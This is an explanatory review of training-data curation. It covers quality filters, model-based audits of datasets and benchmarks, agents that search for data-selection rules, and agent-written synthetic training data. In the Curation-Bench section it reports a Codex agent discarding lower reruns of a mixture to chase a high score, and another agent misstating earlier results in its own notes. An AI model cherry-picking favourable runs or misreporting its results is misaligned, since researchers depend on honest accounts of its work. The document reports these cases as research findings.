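N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and Q is the quality of the dataset, with 1 for clean and representative data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If we assume for simplicity that Q is the useful share of the documents and that β equals γ, only D × Q matters. This is the number of useful documents, which the filter has cut from 200 to 160. A team with enough compute to train on all 1,000 documents should therefore skip the filter. A team that can only train on 240 would get 48 useful documents by choosing at random and 160 by filtering. Filtering saves compute when there is more text than anyone can train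 on. How far that is still true for the largest models is a separate question.

### Filters in developers' own pipelines

Model-based filtering is standard practice, but developers rarely publish the settings. In a lecture, Held, who worked on pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, lists both models as examples of classifier filtering, along with Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. The lecture leaves out the reference set and the cut-off, which another team would need to reproduce the filtering.

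*From Data to Device* (2026) describes a smaller project, a German-first model with 2.7 billion parameters for use on phones. A language model graded part of the collected text for educational value, and a regression model then scored all of it. As a check that few teams publish, the developers also trained a model on the text their filters had rejected, and that model performed worst. Simple pattern-matching rules already gave a considerable gain, so the improvement did not come entirely from the language model's grades.

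### Defects that nobody has pointed out

A filter scores documents against an existing standard, but curators also have to notice problems that nobody has described, such as a label that contradicts its text. *DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) contains 221 real defects that users or maintainers had reported on eight data-sharing platforms. In one, the file contains 190 stories instead of the documented 194. The best model found 29.86% of the defects without help. The best result was 78.28% with a hint that described the problem, named the file and gave some of the context. This gap is consistent with the results on planted patterns in tables, where agents did well at questions that revealed what kind of fault to look for.

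The newest models in that test date from early 2025, and most of them read the files as text without running code on them. At about the same time, *RADAR* (2025) similarly found that models that handled clean tables decently did much worse once the tables contained missing values, outliers or contradictions.

Models appear to do better in later audits, although these mostly examine benchmarks rather than training data. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software settings, and asked whether they were consistent with each other. On 50 biology tasks in which experts had already found 24 problems, the best single model identified 13 exactly, and five models together identified 20. The audit cost under $15. The models also found 12 defects in another benchmark that several rounds of human review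 had missed, and its authors confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions named one heart-recording file but the reference solution opened another.

Someone still has to sort the models' reports. The five models produced 383 findings on the biology tasks, many of them repeats or minor points, but reviewing the findings that matched no known problem took less than an hour. Using the models saves labour because checking a contradiction between two files is much quicker than finding it.

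In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to audit 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two well-known coding and terminal benchmarks by nearly 10%. This is limited evidence that the agent identified faulty tasks, because removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise scores.

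Comparing several models' answers can also reveal wrong labels. *SALUS* (2026) has models write database queries independently and looks for cases where they agree with one another but contradict the official answer. Of 68 errors in a random sample, 47 had remained after experts re-annotated the data. Like repeated runs of one agent, this method can't expose a mistake that all the models share.

Agents sometimes notice a defect in training data without being asked to check for one, though the evidence here is a single case. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes two sets of agents that were improving a program for Quran recitations. Both flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled and refused to fit the program to it, and human reviewers agreed that the label was wrong.

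### Whether catching defects improves the model

Finding errors in training data matters for model development only if correcting them helps training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, using SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems for reinforcement learning. The model being trained reads a description of a bug, writes a fix, and earns a reward if the fix passes hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for tests that would reject a correct fix. They had to confirm each suspected case by writing a reasonable alternative fix and showing that it failed.

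The models judged 55% of the 2,001 tasks faulty by this standard. One task requires a warning that a feature will be removed but doesn't give the wording, and the hidden test accepts only one exact sentence. Two of the researchers, who had not seen the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 flagged requirements, so some of the 55% is open to dispute.

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 audited tasks or 512 original tasks of the same difficulty. Averaged over three runs each, the models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two held-out benchmarks. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two groups' scores overlapped on each benchmark taken separately.

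A simpler filter, which drops the tasks that a model never solves, gave no such gain. Developers often use it on the theory that those tasks are too hard. Among the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. But when all eight attempts at a task fail, reinforcement learning has nothing to compare, so the task teaches the model almost nothing, good or bad. The damage comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes passes by matching an arbitrary detail, and the filter keeps those. As with EL2N, an error rate can't separate a hard example from a wrong one.

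The study is the best evidence here that automated judgement can produce better training data, because it compares equal amounts of data on held-out tests. But the auditing models are far stronger than the one they helped to train, so, as with distillation, the gain may not carry over to frontier models. The audit also did less about tests that accept wrong fixes. About a quarter of the fixes that passed were wrong, and adding tests that caught some of them made no detectable difference to the scores.

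### Dialects, minority topics and rare knowledge

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that a filter built on Wikipedia, books and news makes a value judgement about whose writing counts. In its test on articles from American high school newspapers, a copy of GPT-3's filter favoured those from larger schools in wealthier and more urban areas. According to *Language Models* (2023), a guide for general readers, the scores also don't correspond to how truthful a text is or whether it won a Pulitzer prize.

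Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 public training sets. They found it in about 0.03% of the documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that passed the educational filter. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove such text than text in mainstream English.

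These figures are less reliable than they look. Deas and colleagues used an automatic detector to find the texts, and had native speakers check a sample from another dataset. The speakers saw features of the language in fewer than a third of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 0.8 or more, the same threshold used to test the filters. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter should remove. The school newspapers are more reliable evidence because students wrote them.

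Rare knowledge is harder to study, but a filter can discard most of it without changing the overall totals. Suppose ten of the 200 useful documents in the example are posts like the printer fix, and the filter keeps two of them and 158 of the other 190. It still keeps 240 documents, 67% of them useful, but eight of the ten rare fixes are gone. Nait Saada and colleagues saw something similar in their reference sets. As they filtered more strictly, their models became much worse at predicting the trusted documents that most resembled ordinary web pages, while benchmark accuracy generally went up.

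The objection justifies avoiding a single strict cut-off, but not training on everything, since the German project's rejected text produced the worst model. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats the value of quality filters as an open question and mentions developers who relied on strict deduplication instead. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters to remove bad text rather than to select a small elite set. Ranking documents within each topic, as in Olmo 3, also helps, because the printer post is then compared with other posts about printers rather than with encyclopedia articles. None of these measures shows what useful text a filter has removed. An agent that sets the cut-off by benchmark scores won't detect missing dialects or printer fixes unless the benchmark covers them.

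## Agents that search for better data-selection rules

Every quality filter has settings that someone must choose, such as the reference text, the cut-off and the share to take from each source. Researchers usually build a dataset, train a model on it, check the scores, then adjust the settings and try again. Each round needs a person to read the results and decide what to change next. In 2026, several groups gave that job to agents.

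### The search loop

The agent searches for a good data policy, which is an executable rule that turns a pool of candidate data into a training set. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, define the task in two lines:

- D_π = π(D_pool), with |D_π| ≤ B
- S(π) = E(T(M₀, D_π))

The policy π picks a training set D_π from the pool, up to a budget of B examples. A fixed recipe T trains the starting model M₀ on that set, and a fixed set of tests E gives the score S(π). The agent reads the score and writes a new policy. Because the starting model, recipe and tests never change, a difference between two scores must come from the data or from chance.

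The Olmo 3 team did something similar when it fitted a formula to the results of small training runs, but its formula could only adjust the proportions of sources and topics. An agent can try any rule it can program, including one that combines perplexity, length and topic in a new way.

### Choosing 10,000 examples out of 665,000

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark called Curation-Bench on this definition. Its main task uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. The pool has 665,298 examples from six sources, and more than half of them use COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The agent may keep 10,000 examples, or 1.5% of the pool. The score is an average over eight benchmarks that test skills such as reading text in images and solving math problems with diagrams.

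Each agent had three sessions of ten iterations, and each session's result is its highest score. These are in-loop scores because the agents saw their scores on all eight benchmarks. The agents could not change the training or the tests, and the software rejected any dataset that overlapped heavily with the text of the test questions. The agents had little trouble running the experiments, and fewer than ten of more than 500 iterations crashed for reasons other than outside faults.

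| Training data | Examples | Average score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.8 | 0% |
| Random, average of ten runs | 10,000 | 31.9 | 37% |
| Random, best of ten runs | 10,000 | 32.5 | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10,000 | 32.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10,000 | 33.2 | 53% |
| ARDS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.2 | 53% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 10,000 | 33.3 | 54% |
| ICONS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.3 | 54% |
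| LESS, a published method | 10,000 | 33.6 | 58% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 10,000 | 33.7 | 59% |
| The whole pool | 665,298 | 37.1 | 100% |

The last column compares each result with the gain from training on everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 28.8 to 33.7, and the whole pool raises it to 37.1:

(33.7 − 28.8) / (37.1 − 28.8) = 4.9 / 8.3 = 59%

The agent's choices added about 22 of the 59 percentage points it recovered with 1.5% of the data. Choosing 10,000 examples at random already recovers 37% on average, because the model learns a lot from almost any small set of picture questions.

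### The best of ten random runs

Part of what the agent added comes from having ten tries. The highest of ten scores is usually well above the average, even if nothing has improved. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected highest of n scores is

μ + c_n σ

where c_n depends only on the number of tries and is about 1.54 for ten. The random runs had a mean of 31.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the expected best of ten is 31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3, or about 32.4. The actual best was 32.5. An agent that ignored all its feedback and submitted ten random samples would therefore report about 32.4 or 32.5, which makes the best random run the fair baseline. Against it, Claude Code gained 1.2 points, not the 1.8 points by which it beat the average random run.

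A gain of 1.2 points is still too large to attribute to lucky draws, since 33.7 is six standard deviations above the random mean. But the comparison with published methods is closer than it looks, because their scores are averages over repeated runs and the agents' are the best from each session. LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks, averaged 33.6. It used ten times as much computing for selection as for the final training, about as much as ten agent iterations. So with the same computing, a 2024 method did about as well as the best agent, even though its score was an average and the agent's was the highest of ten. The agent did save labour, because it wrote its own code, while Kang and colleagues had to program LESS from scratch and adapt it to images.

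Chance also affects scores within a single session. In one Claude Code session, most of the improvement came from the agent's first policy, which dropped the examples without pictures, balanced the remaining sources and scored 33.06. After that, the agent mostly moved quotas between sources, a few hundred examples at a time. The three best scores were 33.63, 33.70 and 33.74, which are too close together to show that any of these mixtures is better than the others.

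A Codex session better illustrates the size of the noise. The agent found a mixture rich in images of text that scored 33.27, then tried the same mixture with different random seeds and got 32.40 and 32.11. The three scores average 32.6, which is a better estimate of how well the mixture works than the highest score alone, and is barely above the best random run. Instead of averaging, the agent discarded the two lower results, adjusted the mixture slightly and scored 33.53, the best score of the session.

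When Kang and colleagues extended sessions from ten iterations to 50, the average result kept rising. Here too, luck could account for some of this, because a longer session has more chances to produce a high score. But the expected best of 50 random runs is about 32.6, just 0.2 higher than for ten, so luck would explain only a small rise.

### Optional advice and compulsory methods

Without guidance, the agents rarely tried a new kind of policy, so Kang and colleagues gave Claude Code four scaffolds. One offered an optional list of strategies, and another offered an optional library of short cards, each describing a published method. A third required the agent to justify every change with an observation, a hypothesis and evidence from earlier runs. The fourth required it to pick a published method for every iteration, explain why the method applied, and adapt it into working code, and also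 to vary the type of method.

| Scaffold | Average session best | Highest session | Iterations that tried a new kind of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional cards on published methods | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Compulsory justification | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Compulsory adaptation of a method | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

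The optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its code. The agent would mention clustering or training dynamics and then adjust the quotas again. Kang and colleagues call this rational over a short horizon, because a small change to a working policy will probably give a small gain, while an unfamiliar method may waste one of only ten tries.

Compulsory adaptation forced the agent to take that risk. In the session that reached 34.9, its first five policies all scored below its random baseline of 32.19. They included two ways of removing near-copies and one that used a language model to grade quality. The sixth policy, a rough version of EL2N, scored 33.71. The agent ran the starting model on 50,000 examples and kept the 10,000 that the model predicted worst. It suspected that some of these were corrupt rather than hard, which is the ambiguity of error scores described earlier. Three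 iterations later, it removed the examples with the very highest error on the answer text, and the score rose to 34.86.

The result is higher than the scores ICONS (34.5) and ARDS (34.1) achieved with 100,000 examples, but it comes from a single training run, the best of many. The scaffold's average was only 0.3 above the average with no advice, and its worst session scored 32.6. Claude Code with an older model, Sonnet 4.6, scored 34.2 with no advice. There is good evidence that compulsory adaptation makes the agent try different methods, but only weak evidence that it raises the typical score. Codex also scored higher with compulsory adaptation (34.28) than without advice (33.53).

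Surprisingly, requiring the agents to justify their choices with evidence lowered both of their scores. One likely reason is that the evidence was mostly noise. The agent had only one training run for each policy, yet it wrote a theory to explain every rise and fall on each benchmark. It also misread some of the results it cited. In one note, it wrote that three earlier changes had all made the model crash on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, but one of them had lowered the score only from 34.7 to 34.1. It recorded the score for another as 26.0, but the score in the log was 28.7.

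The compulsory scaffolds also banned a list of simple tactics and changed how the agent kept its log. Kang and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so either may also help explain the result. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified which iterations counted as a new kind of policy, so those percentages also depend on its classifications.

### Pools with more to remove

An agent's potential gain depends on the pool and the budget. Codex beat the average random run by 1.4 points when it could keep 10,000 examples, by 0.7 with 20,000 and by 0.6 with 50,000. A larger random sample contains more of the useful examples, which leaves the agent less room to improve on it.

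Claude Code also gained only 0.4 points over random selection with two other starting models, and 0.4 with a different pool. If scores vary as much in these settings as in the main task, the best of ten random runs would beat the average random run by 0.46 points, so these gains may be due to luck alone.

The clearest success came from a much rougher pool of 8.8 million pictures and captions collected from the web. The agent chose pairs from the pool, and the software trained a small model from scratch to match pictures with captions. Training on everything scored 0.134. A strong human-designed filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption agree best, scored 0.147. The agent reached 0.166. Scores for the human filter varied by only 0.003 between runs, so picking the best of ten tries would add about 0.005 by luck, a quarter of the agent's lead. Web captions are often wrong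 or irrelevant, so a selection rule has much more to remove than it does in a set of prepared questions and answers.

Larger experiments on text had similar results. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes agents that designed separate cleaning rules for each category of web text. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of the cleaned text, averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks, 3.96 points more than with the raw data. The cleaned text also beat DCLM and FineWeb-Edu under the same training budget, which is stronger evidence because those datasets are much harder to beat than raw text. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) presents a similar system that tests each rule on a sample of documents, diagnoses the result, and refines the rule over several generations.

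The method also works on post-training data. In *CurateEvo* (2026), an agent studies the tasks that a newly trained model failed and revises the code that prepared its training examples. The tasks come from a development set that is kept out of the training data, but the agent sees them in every round, so the gains may not carry over to new tests.

### A dataset swap that saved 27% of training time

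A better dataset can be worth a great deal, as a public contest in cheap training shows. nanochat is a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training a language model from scratch. Its leaderboard records how many hours people need to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a collection of 22 tasks called CORE. In March 2026, a contributor replaced the training text, FineWeb-Edu, with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. The time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours:

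(2.76 − 2.02) / 2.76 = 27%

The two records before it had each saved about 5%, by changing the model or the training settings.

The exact saving is slightly uncertain. The nanochat rules require a CORE score above 0.2565, and according to those rules the score can be noisy. The FineWeb-Edu record scored 0.2602 and the ClimbMix record 0.2571, so a slightly longer ClimbMix run might be a fairer comparison. The saving is large enough that the extra training time would not eliminate it.

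This gain came from people rather than an agent. A team at Nvidia designed the process behind ClimbMix. The process groups web documents into clusters, scores them with small models and adjusts how much each cluster contributes. Nanochat uses only about the first 2% of the 400-billion-token dataset, which raised the question of whether an agent could find a better 2%.

### The rule that Weco's AutoData found

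In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this question. Most of them work at Weco, a company that makes agents that improve programs by trial and error. Weco's AutoData is unrelated to Meta's Autodata, a system for writing training examples.

The pool was all of ClimbMix, about 553 million documents, and each policy had to choose 14.4 million of them. The agent could use each document's length, its variety of word sequences, its topic and format, and its perplexity under a small language model. To score each policy, the system trained a 125-million-parameter proxy model on a sample of 880,000 of the chosen documents. It did this four times with different seeds and averaged the results. One round took about ten minutes on four chips.

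A search ran for 200 steps. Meng and colleagues ran it with three language models and two targets, which made 1,200 candidate policies. One target was validation loss, the error in predicting ClimbMix documents kept out of the pool, measured in bits per byte of text. The other was the CORE score. GPT-5.5 wrote the best policy for each target. The winner on validation loss, from step 93, works like this:

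1. Take a third of the budget, 4.8 million documents, completely at random.
2. Draw another 28.7 million documents at random as candidates, and put them into groups of three.
3. Score the variety of the wording: s_div = ½ [tanh z(d_avg) + tanh z(d_5)]. Here d_5 is the share of five-token sequences in the document that are distinct, and d_avg is the average share over sequences of one to five tokens. The function z compares a value with what is typical, and tanh squeezes the result to between −1 and 1.
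4. Score how easy the text is to predict: s_ppl = tanh z(−log perplexity).
5. Penalise unusual lengths: s_len = −|tanh z(log length)|.
6. Penalise unusual numbers of characters per token, often a sign of codes or broken text: s_rat = −|tanh z(characters / tokens)|.
7. Add these up, counting easy prediction only as far as the wording is varied: s = s_div + s_ppl × (s_div + 1)/2 + s_len + s_rat.
8. Subtract part of the average score μ_c for documents of the same topic and format: s ← s − ½ λ_c μ_c. The weight λ_c is higher for common combinations.
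9. Add a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score, and keep the highest of each three.

Step 7 addresses a known weakness of perplexity filters. A page that repeats the same slogan is very easy to predict, so a filter that selects for low perplexity will keep it. If such a page has s_div = −0.9, s_ppl = 0.9 and two penalties of 0.3 each, its predictability adds only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and its total is about −1.46. An essay with 0.5 on both measures and two penalties of 0.1 each scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.2, or about 0.68.

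The noise in step 9 turns these scores into chances. In a group of three, the chance of keeping document i is

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + e^(s_3))

If the third document is an ordinary page that scores 0, and we ignore step 8, the essay survives 61% of the time, the ordinary page 31% and the slogans 7%. Without the correction in step 7, the slogans would survive about 15% of the time.

This rule is mild. It leaves about 94% of the pool unexamined, and a third of the documents it keeps are chosen at random. The pool is big enough for groups of more than 50, which would have made selection far stricter, but the agent used groups of three. The best policies from the other two models were just as mild. Gemini 3 Pro's filled 85% of its budget at random. Claude Opus 4.7's kept every topic, format and length in its original proportion and only made spam-like or very short documents less likely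 to be selected. All three models apparently learned from the search to leave ClimbMix mostly unchanged.

### Against people and against chance

Meng and colleagues compared the winning policies with three human-designed methods applied to the same pool: the DCLM classifier, a perplexity filter, and RegMix, which predicts the best mix of topics from 128 small training runs. The agent's policies had lower validation loss than all three methods at every model size. At 125 million parameters, the policy described above had a loss of 0.9475, compared with 0.9550 for RegMix and 0.9954 for the DCLM classifier.

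But random sampling scored 0.9484, and it also beat the human methods at every size. The human methods were a weak baseline here, partly because the validation text is itself a sample of ClimbMix. A random selection matches its distribution, while any strong filter moves the training data away from it. A filter that loses to random sampling on this measure isn't necessarily bad, but the agent has to beat random sampling before any improvement can be credited to its search.

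The table sets each policy against random sampling on the measure it was searching for. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Parameters | Loss, random (lower is better) | Loss, agent | CORE, random (higher is better) | CORE, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.1041 ± 0.0125 | 0.1142 ± 0.0023 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.1403 ± 0.0034 | 0.1430 ± 0.0094 |
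| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7802 | 0.2053 ± 0.0065 | 0.2009 ± 0.0015 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7349 | 0.2364 ± 0.0011 | 0.2389 ± 0.0072 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7065 | 0.2609 ± 0.0058 | 0.2727 ± 0.0128 |

At 125 million parameters, the size used in the search, the agent's rule gave a loss 0.0009 (0.1%) lower than a random sample did. This difference is tiny but probably real, because it is larger than the variation between seeds. At 1.3 billion parameters, the random sample did slightly better.

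Meng and colleagues report that Weco's AutoData has the best loss up to 897 million parameters, but this is true only if one takes the better of its two policies at each size. At 537 and 897 million, the policy that the agent had tuned for CORE has the best loss, although it was clearly worse than random sampling at 125 million. Someone choosing a policy by its loss on the proxy would have picked the other one and gained nothing at 897 million.

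The CORE results look more promising. At 1.3 billion parameters, the agent's policy averaged 0.2727 against 0.2609, a gain of 0.0118, or 4.5%. The uncertainty is almost as large. With three runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0128²/3 + 0.0058²/3) ≈ 0.0081

so the gain is about one and a half standard errors, and a difference of that size turns up by chance fairly often. It would take about a dozen runs of each to have a good chance of confirming a true gain of 0.0118. At 537 million parameters the policy scored below random sampling, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the gains on CORE are not statistically significant.

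During the search, the CORE policy scored 7.3 standard deviations above random sampling. When the two were compared again at the same model size, the policy led by only 0.0101, less than one standard deviation of the random runs. The two figures may measure the spread differently, but the lead should shrink somewhat on a retest when a policy is chosen for having the best of 200 noisy scores.

According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), small proxies also tend to give misleading results on harder skills such as mathematics and code, because a tiny model trained on little data hardly learns them. A search that relies on such a proxy can't reward data that would help only a larger model.

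### Research or tuning

On Curation-Bench, the agents without advice mostly adjusted the settings of policies they already had, whereas a researcher may also try a new kind of policy and tries to find out why a change worked. Only 27% of Claude Code's iterations moved to a new kind of policy. When an agent reran a promising mixture with new seeds, it used the runs to look for a higher score, not to measure the noise.

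The searches with Weco's AutoData had 20 times as many steps but were almost as narrow. In the searches on validation loss, 91% of GPT-5.5's policies chose documents by comparing them in small groups. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each used fixed quotas in 87.5% of their policies and never used small groups. Each model seems to have settled early on one kind of program. Giving the search more features didn't help either. In a test on part of the pool, a search limited to two simple measures of wording and length did as well as one with all eight features.

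The agents did have some real ideas. Counting low perplexity only when the wording is varied is a sensible fix for a known fault. More unusually, the policy tuned for CORE raises a document's score if the documents stored near it also score well, on the theory that some stretches of the corpus are cleaner than others. GPT-5.5 tried this without being told to. Claude Code also came up with its own combination of EL2N and a filter for corrupt answers, but only because the scaffold made it work through published methods, from papers that people had chosen.

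Neither study compares the agent with an ordinary optimisation program that has no language model, which would best separate the two explanations. Such a program could adjust the six source quotas on Curation-Bench over the same ten tries. If it also reached 33.7, the agent's knowledge of data would have added nothing to the score. A few experienced curators could also take the same ten tries, and they might spend most of them on quotas too. The closest method to an ordinary optimisation program in the ClimbMix experiment is RegMix. It did worse than both the agent and random sampling, so the agent's advantage there was mainly that it could write a rule that changed very little.

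An agent that tunes a data-selection rule overnight saves a researcher's time, whether or not the tuning counts as research. But on Curation-Bench, tuning produced smaller gains than changing methods. Adjusting quotas never took Claude Code with Opus 4.7 past 34.0, and the one session that went well beyond that changed methods after five failures in a row. To get such results from today's agents, a team has to supply the methods, require the agent to use them, and pay for enough repeated runs to distinguish an improvement from random variation between seeds.

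## Synthetic training data written by AI agents

A data policy can only select examples that are already in the pool. If nobody has written about a certain kind of software fault, no selection rule will find examples of it. Developers can pay people to write the missing examples or have a model write them. A model is much cheaper, but its examples may be wrong, too easy or all alike. The main methods differ in how tightly they control what the model writes.

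### From loose prompts to tested examples

Self-Instruct gives the model the most freedom. A developer writes a small set of instructions with answers and shows the model a few at a time. The model writes new ones in the same style, and simple rules remove broken entries and near-copies. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) note that neither Self-Instruct nor its early successors directly control the difficulty or quality of the examples. The model also bases its answers on what it learned in training, so a date it gets wrong goes into the new training set uncorrected.

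In grounded generation, the model reads a document and writes a question that can be answered from it. For example, a forum post about a crashing printer could become a question about the crash, with the fix as its answer. This reduces invented facts, and the examples vary more because each starts from a different document. A later version, CoT Self-Instruct, has the model reason step by step ("chain of thought") before writing the example.

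Rephrasing leaves the model even less freedom, because only the wording changes. A quality filter would probably discard the printer post for its typos, but a model could rewrite it as a clear paragraph and keep the fix. It could also write several versions, so that the training data states the same fact in different ways. But a model with little knowledge of printers might change an unfamiliar error code to a wrong one. Software can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the names and numbers in the original and the rewrite.

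Some tasks come with an automatic check of the answer. In software, a developer can take a working program with tests, introduce a bug that makes a test fail, and ask a model to fix it. The model earns a reward for any fix that passes the tests. According to *Training Data for Coding Assistants*, researchers at Stanford and Alibaba built a pipeline called SWE-smith that produces such tasks automatically from real code repositories. The check is only as reliable as the tests, and the audit of SWE-Gym described earlier classified 55% of its tasks as faulty.

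Agents can also revise the examples they write. An agent can have other models attempt an example, read their answers, and rewrite the example if it was too easy or unclear. This happens before any training, so it takes far less compute than training a model on the data and revising the data afterwards.

### What developers have disclosed

The most detailed disclosure is for Olmo 3. Its synthetic midtraining tokens made up about 1% of all the tokens it had been trained on by the end of midtraining. Models wrote a much larger share of the post-training data, including the reasoning in many of the worked examples. Synthetic data can therefore be a tiny share of a model's total training data and still dominate the stages that teach it mathematics or reasoning.

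Companies with larger models have said less. Kulikov and colleagues at Meta wrote in July 2026 that performance improvements increasingly come from synthetic data created by the model itself, but they gave no figures for Meta's own products. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDataBench* that frontier laboratories and data companies have people work with a coding agent to produce tasks for training agents, and that an expert still has to specify what a correct result looks like. On this account, much of the writing is already automated, but people still decide what to write and whether it is correct.

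### How Meta's Autodata writes a question

Meta's Autodata tries to automate those decisions too. In its main experiment, several models divide the work of producing questions about computer science research for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Role | Model | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Kimi-K2.6 | Directs the others and tells the challenger what to change |
| Challenger | Kimi-K2.6 | Writes the question, a reference answer and a scoring rubric |
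| Weak solver | Qwen3.5-4B | Attempts the question and should struggle |
| Strong solver | Qwen3.5-397B | Attempts the question and should succeed |
| Judge | Kimi-K2.6 | Scores the answers against the rubric |

The challenger starts from a published paper. It writes some background, a question, an answer, and a rubric of about 13 weighted criteria. A quality check rejects questions whose background gives the answer away. Each solver then attempts the question three times, and the judge marks every attempt criterion by criterion. The agent accepts a question only if the average scores meet three conditions:

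- strong ≥ 0.65
- weak < 0.50
- strong − weak ≥ 0.20

If the strong solver can't answer a question, the question may be impossible or badly worded. The weak solver has little to learn from a question it already answers well. A question on which the strong solver averages 0.66 and the weak one 0.48 meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the gap between their scores is only 0.18.

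After a rejection, the main agent tells the challenger what went wrong, and the challenger tries a different angle on the same paper. Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. Of 880 sampled failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak solver, and 13% because the strong solver could not answer it reliably. The first attempt was usually a broad question about the paper's main idea, which a small model can answer plausibly without following the argument. Later attempts asked about specific steps of an algorithm or the reasons for a design choice.

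| | CoT Self-Instruct | Meta's Autodata |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 |

On questions written with plain prompting, a model about a hundred times larger than the weak solver scored only 0.019 higher. The agent's questions widened the gap to 0.314, but much of this increase follows from the rules, since the agent discards every question with a gap below 0.20. Each solver also made only three attempts per question, so a question could pass because the weak solver was unlucky. However, luck does not seem to explain much of the difference. On 100 held-out questions of each kind, the weak solver later averaged 0.630 on the plain ones and 0.366 on the agent's, a wider difference than during generation.

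### Training on the accepted questions

Kulikov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the weak solver, one on 1,300 questions generated by plain prompting and the other on 1,300 generated by the agent. They tested both copies on the two sets of held-out questions.

| Training data | Plain test set | Agent's test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| CoT Self-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.500 |
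| Meta's Autodata | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Training on the agent's questions roughly doubled the gain on the harder test set, from 0.134 to 0.266. The model trained on them also did better on the easier set, even though the other model had trained on questions of the same kind. This is good evidence for the second premise, although the baseline was another synthetic dataset rather than the best human-made one.

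The agent's dataset took far more computing to make, however. The agent went through more than 10,000 papers to get 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left only 1,300. Each accepted question went through several rounds of writing, with up to six solver attempts per round. Plain prompting could have produced many more questions with the same computing, but a related result suggests that they would not have closed the gap. In mathematics and physics, training on 9,000 of the agent's problems improved the model by 3.2 percentage points on held-out questions, while training on those plus 9,000 problems from plain prompting improved it by 2.7.

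The mathematics and physics results are otherwise less impressive. On an outside benchmark of 2,113 problems, training on the agent's data raised accuracy from 50.4% to 51.5%, while the plain data raised it to 51.1%. Much of the improvement on the agent's own held-out problems came from shorter answers. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning, and about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right did so because the trained model finished within the limit.

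### Legal questions that were too hard

In law, plain prompting had the opposite problem. When the challenger wrote questions from court opinions and other legal documents, the strong solver averaged 0.717 and the weak solver 0.159. Most of these questions would have passed the thresholds used for computer science, but the weak solver would have learned very little from many of them.

The reason is the training method, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. In its usual form, an answer with reward r_i gets the advantage

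A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If five answers score 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.28, and the model learns to write more like the last three. If all five score zero, the model learns nothing, as with the SWE-Gym tasks that a model never solves.

For law, Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that read the solvers' attempts and decided whether the question was suitable for GRPO. After an average of about five rounds, the weak solver's score rose to 0.283, and the gap narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415. The spread of the weak solver's scores on the same question grew by more than half. The agent had made computer science questions harder and legal questions easier, and both changes gave the weak solver more to learn from.

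The legal test was PRBench-Legal, an outside benchmark with 500 questions and rubrics written by experts.

| Model | GPT-5 as grader | Kimi-K2.6 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CoT Self-Instruct | 0.377 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Meta's Autodata | 0.441 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no extra training | 0.404 | 0.358 |

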